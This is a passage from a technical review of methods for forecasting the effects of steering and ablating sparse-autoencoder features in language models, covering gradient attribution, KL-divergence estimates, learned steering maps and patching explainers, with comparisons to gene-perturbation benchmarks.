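Suppose a feature has a value of 3 at an early token and 1 at the final token, and that $d_f\cdot g_\tau$ is 0.2 at the early token and −0.1 at the final one. Ablating the feature should change the answer's log-probability by $-3(0.2) - 1(-0.1) = -0.5$. Steering the final token at strength 2 should change it by $2(-0.1) = -0.2$. Removing the feature and adding to it both make the answer less likely here, because the feature raises the answer's log-probability at the early token but lowers it at the final one.

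The gradient doesn't depend on the edit, so one backward pass per prompt covers every feature in the dictionary. Steering each of 16,384 features on 1,755 prompts would take about 29 million model runs, but computing the gradients takes only 1,755 backward passes.

This calculation needs the model's weights, but it gives the output's slope in every direction, including those where observational data leave the effect undetermined. The slope is a local approximation, and it applies only to the output that was differentiated.

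### Small steps and single ablations

Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probe coefficients in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks include recalling capital cities, adding two numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Their grouping of prompts by task, answer and length matters because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts together would mostly pick up differences between the groups. For the main analysis, they used a statistical importance score that accounts for correlations among features to choose which features to test, which gave 756 feature-task pairs.

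For the median of these pairs, the attribution of a unit of steering was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Using the coefficient as a forecast would therefore typically give an effect 20 to 35 times as large as the gradient prediction.

Noise explains part of this gap, because the coefficients come from small groups of prompts. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, noise lowered the median ratio to between 7% and 23%. The observed ratios were even lower in every model, so the gap is real overall. However, only 227 of the 756 individual gaps were statistically significant.

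To check whether the gradient or the coefficient was right, Guo and colleagues steered the ten features with the largest coefficients in each task. They moved the final token's activation by a quarter of its usual variation along each feature's direction. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect for all 380 pairs, and its size almost exactly, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient's accuracy is not very surprising, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and any derivative is accurate for a small enough step.

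Ablation is a harder test because it removes a feature's whole contribution. The researchers ablated the selected features one at a time, for a total of about 43,000 ablations, counting each prompt separately. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Measure and forecast | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign: gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
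| Correct sign: probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error: gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error: mean gradient of similar prompts | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| Average error: probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with the effect: gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with the effect: probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The sign scores cover only ablations that had some effect. The probe does worse than chance because it gives no forecast for features that are inactive at the final token, and a missing forecast counts as wrong. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all the tokens, which removed nearly all of these gaps. The new probes' forecasts still differed in sign from the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases, and the attribution was typically only 6 to 30% as large as the change they implied.

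Replacing a prompt's own gradient with the mean gradient of similar prompts keeps about nine-tenths of the gradient's advantage in average error. So most of the benefit comes from knowing how sensitive the model usually is to an edit, at least among prompts with the same task, answer and length. Using the prompt's own gradient instead of the mean still halves the error in GPT-2 and cuts it by almost three-quarters in Llama.

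The probe is a weak baseline, though. It tends to exaggerate effects, so predicting no change might have given a smaller error, but the comparison didn't include that prediction. The correlations are more informative. In the two Gemma models, the gradient usually predicts the sign correctly but accounts for only about a third of the variation in effects.

In the "Turkish" example from the opening section, the gradient correctly identified the more influential of two features. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the answer's log-probability by 0.015 standard deviations, and the gradient had predicted 0.012. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it by 0.201, and the gradient had predicted 0.224.

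The effects of editing several features at once are harder to predict. On a prompt about the language of Italy, gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, by 0.176 and 0.316 standard deviations, but the ablations made it less likely, by 0.142 and 0.066. Attribution patching is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of a joint edit as the sum of the effects of the single edits. Like the additive baseline from gene experiments, it misses interactions, though it adds predicted single effects rather than measured ones.

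Gradients still helped choose sets of features. Guo and colleagues used some prompts to select up to ten features per task, then ablated them together on other prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The effect was also larger than for sets chosen by the importance score in 23 of the 28, but that difference was not statistically significant.

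The comparison favours attribution in one respect, because the attribution rule is designed to select the set with the largest combined effect and so avoids features that cancel out. The correlation, rank-test and coefficient rules ignore sign, so they can combine features with opposite effects. A larger effect may also include unwanted changes, so it is not always better.

### When steering is strong enough to matter

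Steering is useful only if it changes what the model writes, which usually takes more than a tiny displacement. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the steering test with displacements of one, two and five times each feature's maximum observed activation. The ranges below span the four models.

| Measure | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction off by more than half: features chosen by importance | 4–24% | 65–74% |
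| Prediction off by more than half: features chosen by coefficient | 7–15% | 39–60% |
| Model's top answer changes: features chosen by importance | 5–22% | 30–68% |
| Model's top answer changes: features chosen by coefficient | 2–7% | 15–34% |

The gradient usually predicts the effect of steering fairly well at a strength of one maximum activation, but at five it fails for most of the features chosen by importance. Steering often changes the answer at these strengths. Within each set of features chosen by importance, attribution identified the most influential feature in all 28 combinations of model and task for small steps, in 16 at one maximum activation, and in 5 at five. Random choice would succeed in about 3 of the 28. Even at five maximum activations, the gradient was closer than the probe coefficient to the measured effect for at least 95% of pairs.

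These figures probably understate the errors in practice, because Guo and colleagues steer each feature up and down, then take half the difference between the two results, scaled to one unit of steering. Suppose the output is $x + x^2$ and the activation starts at $x = 0$, where the slope is 1. Steering up by 1 raises the output by 2, and steering down by 1 leaves it unchanged. Half the difference is 1, so the gradient's prediction appears perfect even though it is wrong by 1 in each direction.

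Researchers use steering strengths both below and above this limit. Cho and colleagues use average activations, which are below the maximum, though two of their three versions can steer many layers at once. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature up to fifty times.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured how generated text changes over a wide range of steering strengths. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B is most active when the model generates text saying that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or feelings. They prompted the model with eight questions about its nature, such as whether it is sentient, and steered this feature at every token.

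| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering the feature in either direction produced fewer disclaimers, although its label suggests that amplifying it would produce more. A first-order forecast cannot match this pattern because it is a straight line through the unsteered model's result, so if it predicts fewer disclaimers in one direction, it must predict more in the other. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measure steering strength against the length of the model's activations (500 is about a third of the average length on their prompts), so their scale doesn't convert directly to Guo and colleagues' scale.

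At strength 500, a contemplative voice often replaced disclaimers, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. The switch was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing a similar feature at strength 200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share in which the model calls itself "we" from 6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as normal. A gradient computed only for disclaimers would not have predicted the new voice. Such switches may be uncommon, since a screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent one. However, Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the strengths that changed its style, which made coherent switches hard to find.

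Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three related Qwen features together. Suppressing any one of them at strength 500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three sometimes replaced the content with meaningless codes, which they detected in 7 of 72 outputs. Moving the activations about as far in random directions caused this in 6 of 2,400 outputs. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for size, never caused it but did other damage, so the size of an edit doesn't determine what kind of damage it does.

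### Predicting the size of the whole change

Attribution patching forecasts an edit's effect on one chosen output, but side effects may appear anywhere in the vocabulary. Duan measured the total change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and is never negative. Its slope is therefore zero at the unedited model and its leading term is quadratic, so a first-order forecast would always predict no change.

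Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, computes this term. For an edit $\delta$ to the activation $h$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the vector of first-order logit changes from the edit, and the variance weights each token by its original probability $p$. The matrix $G$ combines the model's sensitivity to the edit with those probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the edit changes their logits by 0.2 and −0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the predicted divergence is 0.02. If both logits rise by 0.2, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

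Picozzi tested the formula on 303 ablations of single SAE features in Pythia-410M. Predicted and measured divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997. Activation magnitude, which requires only observation, had a rank correlation of 0.896 with measured divergence.

Activation magnitude predicts well here because zero-ablation makes a larger edit when a feature is more active. The predicted divergence for a feature with activation $z$ is $\tfrac12 z^2\,d_f^\top G\,d_f$, so it quadruples when the activation doubles. Steering at a fixed strength removes this advantage, which probably helps explain why activation magnitude was a poor predictor in Duan's experiments. Even for ablation, activation magnitude omits the factor $d_f^\top G\,d_f$, which depends on the model's weights. Including this factor accounts for the improvement from 0.896 to 0.997.

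For a single edit, this calculation may not reduce the work much, because finding how the logits respond takes about as much computation as running the edited model. It reduces the work more when a researcher approximates $G$ once for a prompt and reuses it for many features.

Ranking ablations almost perfectly by total change is also easier than predicting what will change. Swapping the two logit changes in the example makes the other token more likely, but the divergence is still 0.02. In general, the formula gives the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Predicting what will change involves a signed number for every token in the vocabulary, while the size of the change is a single number. Because that size can vary enormously between ablations, a method can rank them correctly despite sizeable errors in each estimate.

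In Picozzi's other results, the better predictor depended on what was being predicted. Attribution patching predicted the size of the effect on a chosen set of tokens with a correlation of 0.987, compared with 0.525 for a selectivity measure, the square of the first-order effect divided by $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. But the selectivity measure was much better at predicting what fraction of the total probability change would fall on the chosen tokens (0.935, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching).

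The matrix $G$ can also help to design an edit that should disturb other outputs least among all edits with the same first-order effect on a target. In tests on 11 models, Picozzi predicted how many times more disturbance would result from steering along the plain gradient than from this edit, for the same effect. The measured ratio was typically 0.967 of the predicted one. On average, it fell from 0.92 to 0.76 of the prediction as interventions grew over the three sizes tested.

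In four models, edits designed on a few prompts also worked on new ones. They changed the models' predictions on reference texts three to six times less than plain gradient steering did. But those texts continued the same prompts that Picozzi had used to limit such changes, so the result doesn't show how well the edits preserve predictions on unrelated text.

### Activations for detecting, gradients for steering

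Gradients can also supply the steering direction. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared several ways of building a direction for a concept across ten models and 15 tasks. For grammatical gender, one method inserts "she" or "he" into the same sentence and averages the difference between the resulting activations. Another leaves the word out and averages the difference between the gradients for predicting "she" and "he" at that point.

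Drechsel and Herbold found that directions built from activations were best at detecting a concept. Directions built from activation gradients were about twice as effective as these for steering, measured by how much they changed the probability of the target word. Changing the model's weights along a gradient direction worked better still, while SAE features had the weakest steering effects on average. The comparison included only steering strengths that kept a measure of general language modelling within 1% of normal, so the gradient methods' larger effects did not come from degrading the model more.

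Timing explains part of the difference. The activations for "she" and "he" differ only after the word has appeared, but steering must act before the model produces it. The gradient is available at that earlier position. However, choosing SAE features from the earlier position raised their average steering effect only from 0.050 to 0.075, far below the effects of the gradient methods.

The advantage of activation gradients over activation differences also largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers together instead of selecting one. The test suits gradients because they describe how to change the probability of the target word, which is what the researchers measured. They did not measure effects on longer texts. The results therefore support using gradients to produce an intended change but provide little evidence about side effects.

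### Using co-activation to weigh connections

Gradients can also trace how features influence one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses sparse features to imitate a model's feed-forward networks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs from that layer onwards. For a given prompt, they correct the transcoder's remaining errors and hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. A feature's contribution is its activation times a connection weight, which they calculate by backpropagating through the model.

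The result is a graph of how the model reached its answer, which implies which features should change when someone suppresses others. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions by reversing the sign of groups of features, and found the results "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 shows separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 weakened the final-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, as the graph implied.

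The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the final 9 to itself. By that logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph was better at predicting which path would weaken than at predicting the new answer.

Steering can change where the model attends, but the researchers also held attention patterns fixed while they perturbed the features, so these tests could not reveal errors caused by such changes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

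A graph covers only one prompt. To describe connections across all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also calculated a fixed weight $V_{ij}$ for the direct path from feature $i$ to feature $j$ through the residual stream. Millions of features share that stream, so almost all pairs have some connection, and many of the largest weights join features that are never active together. The researchers call this interference. They reduce it by multiplying each weight by a co-activation statistic:

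$$V_{ij}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

$a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activations, and the averages run over real text. The fraction is the average activation of feature $i$, weighted toward moments when feature $j$ is strongly active. Suppose one connection has a weight of 5 but its two features are never active together, while another has a weight of 0.5 and a fraction of 4. Their weighted values are 0 and 2, so the second connection now ranks higher.

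For a feature that promotes the names of games, weighting connections by co-activation removed many unrelated ones and left more that made sense. The co-activation statistics add information because the weights show how one feature could affect another, but not how often it does. But Ameisen and colleagues note that some very small weights ranked near the top, so the co-activation statistics had a large influence on the ranking. The method also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature suppresses another, the two will seldom be active together, so the weighting will discount a connection that matters.

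Discounting unused connections could also be a mistake when predicting the effects of steering. In the example, the connection with a weight of 5 has no effect on normal text because its two features never occur together. But it can take effect if someone adds the source feature's direction in a context where the target is active or nearly active. Some side effects of steering may come from such connections, and the raw weights would predict those effects better than the weighted ones. Ameisen and colleagues judged the weighted connections by how interpretable they were, which doesn't show whether they predict steering better than the raw weights.

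## Predictors trained on the results of earlier interventions

Researchers can also steer a model many times and fit a predictor to the results. In genetics, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues made their best forecasts with data from earlier perturbations.

### A linear map from steering vectors to effects

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built an early example called SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). They steer Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 while it continues short openings such as "Last night". They then feed the finished texts back through the model and record the average value of each of 16,384 SAE features. The effect of a steering vector is the difference between these averages and the ones for unsteered texts:

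$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f]$$

Here $f$ lists the feature values. Duan counts changes inside the model on fixed passages, but this method measures changes in what the model writes. In one example, a feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years. The feature itself is not among the ten that change most. Chalnev and colleagues chose this example because it is striking, so it may not be typical.

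To predict such effects, they measured 50,000 steering vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map:

$$\hat y = xM + b$$

The steering vector $x$ has 2,304 entries and unit length, and each column of $M$ belongs to one feature. To raise feature $j$, they steer with

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

A step along the column $M_j$ has a larger predicted effect on feature $j$ than a step of the same length in any other direction. If $M_j$ were $(3, 4)$, the predicted increase would be 5 for a unit step along it and 3 for a unit step along a decoder direction of $(1, 0)$. The second term counteracts $b$, the part of the predicted effect that doesn't depend on the steering vector.

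A more obvious approach is to invert the map, using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to find the vector that comes closest to raising only feature $j$. The table compares both approaches with two standard ways of building a vector. A language model rated the text from 0 to 1 on relevance to the chosen topic and on coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings at the best steering strength, averaged over nine targets such as weddings, London and anger.

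| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse of the map | 0.120 | not reported |
| Decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |

SAE-TS did best on average in both models, but in the larger one, steering with the difference between average activations did better on four of the nine targets.

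The pseudoinverse did badly even though it is the only method that uses the map's predictions for every feature. It fits 16,384 predictions with only 2,304 numbers, and it relies heavily on directions in which the map predicts small changes, where errors in $M$ probably matter most. Chalnev and colleagues do not report how accurately the map predicts the effects of new vectors, so their results show that the map helps produce an intended effect, but not that it forecasts side effects well.

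### How the map compares with the gene model

The linear model for genes predicts the response to perturbation $a$ as $GWp_a + b$. Transposing the steering map gives $M^\top x + b$, where $M^\top$ replaces $GW$ and the steering vector $x$ replaces the target's description $p_a$.

| Part | Gene model | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted response | Change in each gene's expression | Change in each feature's average value |
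| Description of the intervention | Ten numbers, usually inferred from other data | The steering vector itself, 2,304 numbers |
| Description of each response | Ten numbers per gene | None; each feature has its own column |
| Fitted weights | 100 | About 38 million |
| Constant $b$ | Average training response | Fitted together with $M$ |

The gene model has to predict the effect of perturbing a new target from an incomplete description, such as how the target responds to other perturbations. A steering vector describes the edit completely, so the map only has to learn how the language model responds to it. The map also has far more training data than the gene model. It has 2,305 unknowns per feature, including the constant, and 50,000 measured vectors supply about 22 observations for each unknown.

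However, the map predicts a vector's effect only at the strength that raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.5. Chalnev and colleagues chose the strength of each training vector this way. Suppose two directions each raise a feature by 0.01 per unit of strength, but one also disturbs many other features and so raises the loss by 0.5 at a strength of 40 instead of 80. The recorded effects are 0.4 and 0.8, so the map learns that the less disruptive direction is twice as effective. This helps when designing vectors, but someone who wants to forecast a new vector's effect must first run the steered model to find the strength to which the forecast applies.

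The constant $b$ is closely related to the mean baseline, and it equals the average effect of steering if the training vectors average to zero. Most of its largest entries belong to features that are active on a large share of tokens. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that $b$ partly reflects the incoherent text that steering tends to produce. Steering against $b$ alone raised the coherence score from 0.64 to 0.72, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which may have influenced the judge.

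Steering vectors therefore appear to share some effects, as gene perturbations do. Chalnev and colleagues report no comparison between the map and a baseline that predicts the average effect for every new vector. They also don't test how much of SAE-TS's advantage comes from the $b$ term, for example by subtracting the same term from ordinary decoder directions.

### Testing the average effect of steering

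Ong and colleagues did include the average effect in their study of 67 behaviours. They held out one steering direction at a time and ranked the behaviours by how much they predicted steering would raise or lower each one. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for behaviours that a linear probe could recognise reliably.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
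|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Average effect of the other directions | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Propagation through unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Measured effects of the most similar direction | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Agreement between two halves of the data | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The propagation method uses only unsteered text. It fits a regression from the activations at the steering layer to those four or five layers later, applies it to the steering vector, and uses the probes to convert the result into predicted changes in behaviour. Copying the measured effects of the most similar direction already tested did better in all three models, so past interventions contained information that this method missed. That information probably concerns how activations relate to behaviour, because when the researchers replaced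 the predicted change in activations with the one that steering actually caused, the scores hardly improved and in two of the models fell slightly.

The average effect was a weaker baseline than it usually is for genes, probably because the effects of different steering directions partly cancel. A single pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the measured effects, and some directions make answers longer while others make them shorter. The average was still better than the propagation method at identifying which behaviours would change most, but worse at predicting whether a behaviour would rise or fall. Among the tenth of effects that the propagation method predicted to be largest, it got the rise or fall right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

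Copying from the most similar direction may work less well outside this test. Many of the 67 behaviours are related, such as thoroughness and explanation depth, so a held-out direction often closely resembles one of the others. An arbitrary SAE feature might not closely resemble any of them.

### Later work on designing vectors

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reuses the maps that Chalnev and colleagues published, but targets several features at once instead of one. The method selects the features that differ most between texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, leaving out features that are active on more than 1% of tokens. It then uses the map to find a vector that raises or lowers the selected features together. On the same nine targets, this raised the average score from 0.365 to 0.470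 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.347 to 0.398 in Gemma-2-9B. Soo, Chen and colleagues searched for the best number of features to include, while SAE-TS has no equivalent tuning.

Soo and colleagues also measured how steering affects the model's general abilities. On a few hundred knowledge and reasoning questions, Gemma-2-2B stayed close to its normal accuracy at strengths below 50 and got much worse between 50 and 150. The pattern was similar for all four methods they tested, including the two that use the map. The map-based vectors achieve more of the intended behaviour at the same strength, so they may do less damage for a given amount of it, but the test did not measure this.

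Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, designs vectors without measuring any steered text. The method records how often each SAE feature is active in a collection of texts that show the desired behaviour and in a starting collection. It then looks for a vector that would bring the second set of rates closer to the first. To predict how a vector $v$ changes the rate $p_i$ of feature $i$, Morise uses

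$$\Delta p_i \approx \beta\, p_i(1-p_i)\, e_i\cdot v$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $\beta$ is an unknown constant. The dot product is the geometric overlap that Duan's crowding measure approximates. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest for features that are active half the time, and close to zero for those that are almost always or almost never active.

The formula describes the layer where the edit takes place, so Morise also checked later layers. After a single edit at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the feature rates and the target rates at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31 followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as the strength increased. The best strength was similar at each layer. However, the distance combines thousands of features, so the result doesn't show that the formula predicts individual ones. Little of the effect remained at the next token, which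 suggests that steering has to be repeated at every step.

Morise tested the method by asking models for a question on a given topic and steering them towards one of seven kinds of question, such as those about evidence or alternatives. In Gemma-2-9B, the method produced the intended kind more often than a written instruction did for five of the seven kinds. In most cases it also beat a method based on differences in feature activation. But Morise doesn't compare it with SAE-TS, so it is unknown whether 50,000 measured effects produce better vectors than activity rates and SAE weights do.

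### Predicting success from the first steered tokens

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether steering will succeed on a particular prompt. The researchers generated 1.42 million steered texts, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models, two ways of building a vector and many strengths. The concepts range from emojis and upper case to the persona of a lawyer. A language model labelled each text as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer is incoherent). Only 11–23% of texts were successful, depending on the model and method, and the best strength varied widely between concepts.

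Their predictor works only after the intervention has begun. The steered model writes up to six tokens, the unsteered model runs on the same tokens, and the predictor compares their activations at several layers. Among other measurements, it computes the cosine between the change in activations and the steering vector, which shows how much of the change still follows the intended direction. A set of decision trees uses these measurements to choose one of the three labels.

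Fan and colleagues score the predictor by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of predictions of that label that are correct with the share of its true cases that the predictor identifies. A predictor that always gives the same answer scores less than 0.34. The table shows the results for 30 concepts that were not in the predictor's training data.

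| Information used | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length and strength only: difference of averages | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| All measurements: difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Vector length and strength only: probe direction | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All measurements: probe direction | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Using only the vector's length and strength, which are known before steering starts, the predictor scores 0.50–0.64. Adding information from the first tokens raises the score by 0.08–0.17. The predictor detects oversteering best, finding 87–93% of cases, but it misclassifies 20–37% of successes as understeering.

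The predictor is accurate enough to reduce the computation needed to find a good strength. Fan and colleagues used it to rank the possible strengths for each prompt, then generated full texts for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It also generated about 40% as many tokens as trying strengths in increasing order and stopping at the first success. These results don't cover side effects, since the labels record only whether the text contains the concept and answers the prompt.

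*Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) uses signals from the whole steered text. One is the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy of the next-token probabilities. It equals 4 if four tokens each have probability 1/4, and 1 if a single token has probability 1. Another signal measures whether steering moves the probabilities implied by the activations closer to those implied by the steering vector alone. This second signal should help to distinguish healthy variety from random output, since either can produce a high branching factor.

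A regression on these signals and the steering strength accounted for 47% of the variation in one judge's scores and 54% in another's, over 1,152 combinations of model, concept, method and strength. Jafari and colleagues suggest that such signals can predict success before the text is complete, but they computed the signals over all 30 tokens of each output, so the regression can replace the judge but still requires the full steered output. They also split the data by experiment, so the same concept could appear in both training and testing at slightly different strengths. They don't report how well strength alone would predict the scores, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it might do fairly well.

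### Language models that predict patching results

A language model can itself learn to predict the effects of interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from a different prompt. For example, they run a model on "Paris is the capital of" but insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of", then record whether the most likely answer changes from "France" and, if so, to what.

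The predicting model, or explainer, receives the prompt, the position and layers of the patch, and the inserted activation, and answers in a sentence. The activation enters as if it were a word embedding. Most patches change nothing, and a few positions and layers almost always matter, so the researchers balanced the data to stop the explainer from scoring well just by learning these patterns. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and one of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of patching each of the two models.

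| Explainer | Patched model | Fully correct | Correct about whether the answer changes (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | Qwen | 64.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen, trained without the activation | Qwen | 59.9% | 0.77 |
| Llama, trained | Qwen | 54.1% | 0.74 |
| Qwen, untrained | Qwen | 5.0% | 0.24 |
| Llama, trained | Llama | 48.6% | 0.78 |
| Llama, trained without the activation | Llama | 45.2% | 0.74 |
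| Qwen, trained | Llama | 41.7% | 0.75 |
| Llama, untrained | Llama | 3.2% | 0.31 |

Each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal representations to explain itself. But withholding the inserted activation lowered scores by only three or four percentage points, and each model still predicted its own results better without the activation than the other model did with it. Much of the advantage must therefore come from something other than reading the activation. It may arise because two copies of the same model have learned the same facts and would give the same answer without a patch. The explainer must state that answer correctly whenever the patch has no effect.

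The untrained models are weak baselines. On balanced data, a coin toss would have a macro-F1 of about 0.5 for whether the answer changes, and always giving the same answer would score 0.33. Both untrained models did worse than either. A better baseline would predict the most common result for each position and layer. The prompts also list the possible answers, which makes guessing easier. The inserted activations all come from natural prompts, whereas adding an SAE direction can create activations that no prompt produces, so its effect could be harder to predict.

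### What the measurements cost

The predictors differ in how much data they need and in how far the tests went beyond the training cases.

| Predictor | Measurements collected | What was new in testing | Steering needed for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS map | 50,000 vectors at one layer | Accuracy on new vectors not reported | Enough to set the strength |
| Most similar measured direction | About 128,000 texts per model | Directions and behaviours | None |
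| First steered tokens | 135,000 or 337,500 texts per model, depending on the method | Concepts | Up to six tokens |
| Internal indicators | 1,152 combinations of settings | Combinations of settings | A complete 30-token text |
| Patching explainer | Tens of thousands of examples | Individual patches | None |

Chalnev and colleagues used 896 texts of 32 tokens to measure the effects of each feature in their SAE. If they used as many for every training vector, they needed about 45 million texts to train the map. Soo and colleagues worked only at layer 12 because collecting such data is slow and each layer needs its own map.

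Chalnev and colleagues also tried to extend the map to features it does not cover. They used it to find a single rotation that turns decoder directions into effective steering vectors. The rotated vectors scored 0.312 on average, compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS. In principle, the rotation works for features from any SAE at the same layer. But the test features appear to have been among those used to calculate it, so the score doesn't show how well it works for new ones.

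None of the studies shows that data from interventions on one model can be used to predict the effects of steering another. Llama learned to predict the results of patching Qwen, but it was trained on Qwen's own patching data. Fan and colleagues found that their predictor still worked to some extent when they trained it on one way of building vectors and tested it on the other, but they tried this only on Qwen3-1.7B. A developer with a new model would probably have to collect most of the data again.

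Whether that is worthwhile depends on the number of candidates. Ong and colleagues measure one direction by generating 20 texts for each of 96 prompts, or 1,920 texts in all. Their propagation method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered texts, but can then forecast the effects of any number of directions. For a single direction, steering the model and measuring the effects takes about as many texts and is much more accurate. Measuring every direction in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 31 million texts.

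## What the gene results imply for testing steering forecasts

Biologists learned from repeated benchmarks to compare any predictor of gene perturbations with an average, a linear model and a sum of single effects. Researchers who forecast steering can use most of these controls, but need to adapt them because language models are easier to predict than cells in some ways and harder in others.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

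In both cells and language models, an intervention directly changes one or a few of thousands of correlated variables, and researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible interventions. A predictor in either field can score well just by learning what most responses have in common. Unless researchers also test a simple predictor, they will credit a complex one for accuracy that the simple one could match.

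Gradients make it easier to predict the effects of steering in language models, even for directions in which natural activations never vary. But Guo and colleagues found that gradients are unreliable at high steering strengths.

Prediction is also easier when interventions take little effort and can be repeated. Because researchers can measure the exact difference an edit makes on a passage, noise gives the mean baseline less of an advantage than it has in gene experiments. But judging generated text reintroduces some noise. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Agreement with the judge fell to 50% at the highest steering strength.

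Within a single pass, influence in a transformer runs only one way, whereas genes in a cell can form feedback loops. This makes a transformer easier to predict than a cell in general, but harder to predict from covariances, which are the same in both directions. Feedback returns when the model generates text, because each generated token becomes input to later passes, so a forecast that works for a fixed passage may fail for a long answer.

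Steering can also push activations into states that no input produces, which makes prediction harder. A gene perturbation can create unusual states too, but the cells that biologists sequence have survived it, and no similar limit applies to a steering vector. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unfamiliar states explain why steering towards anger produced nearly incoherent text, which averaged 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 8.45 for steering towards joy. If so, data from unsteered text would do little to help predict the incoherence.

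### Whether steering has a shared response

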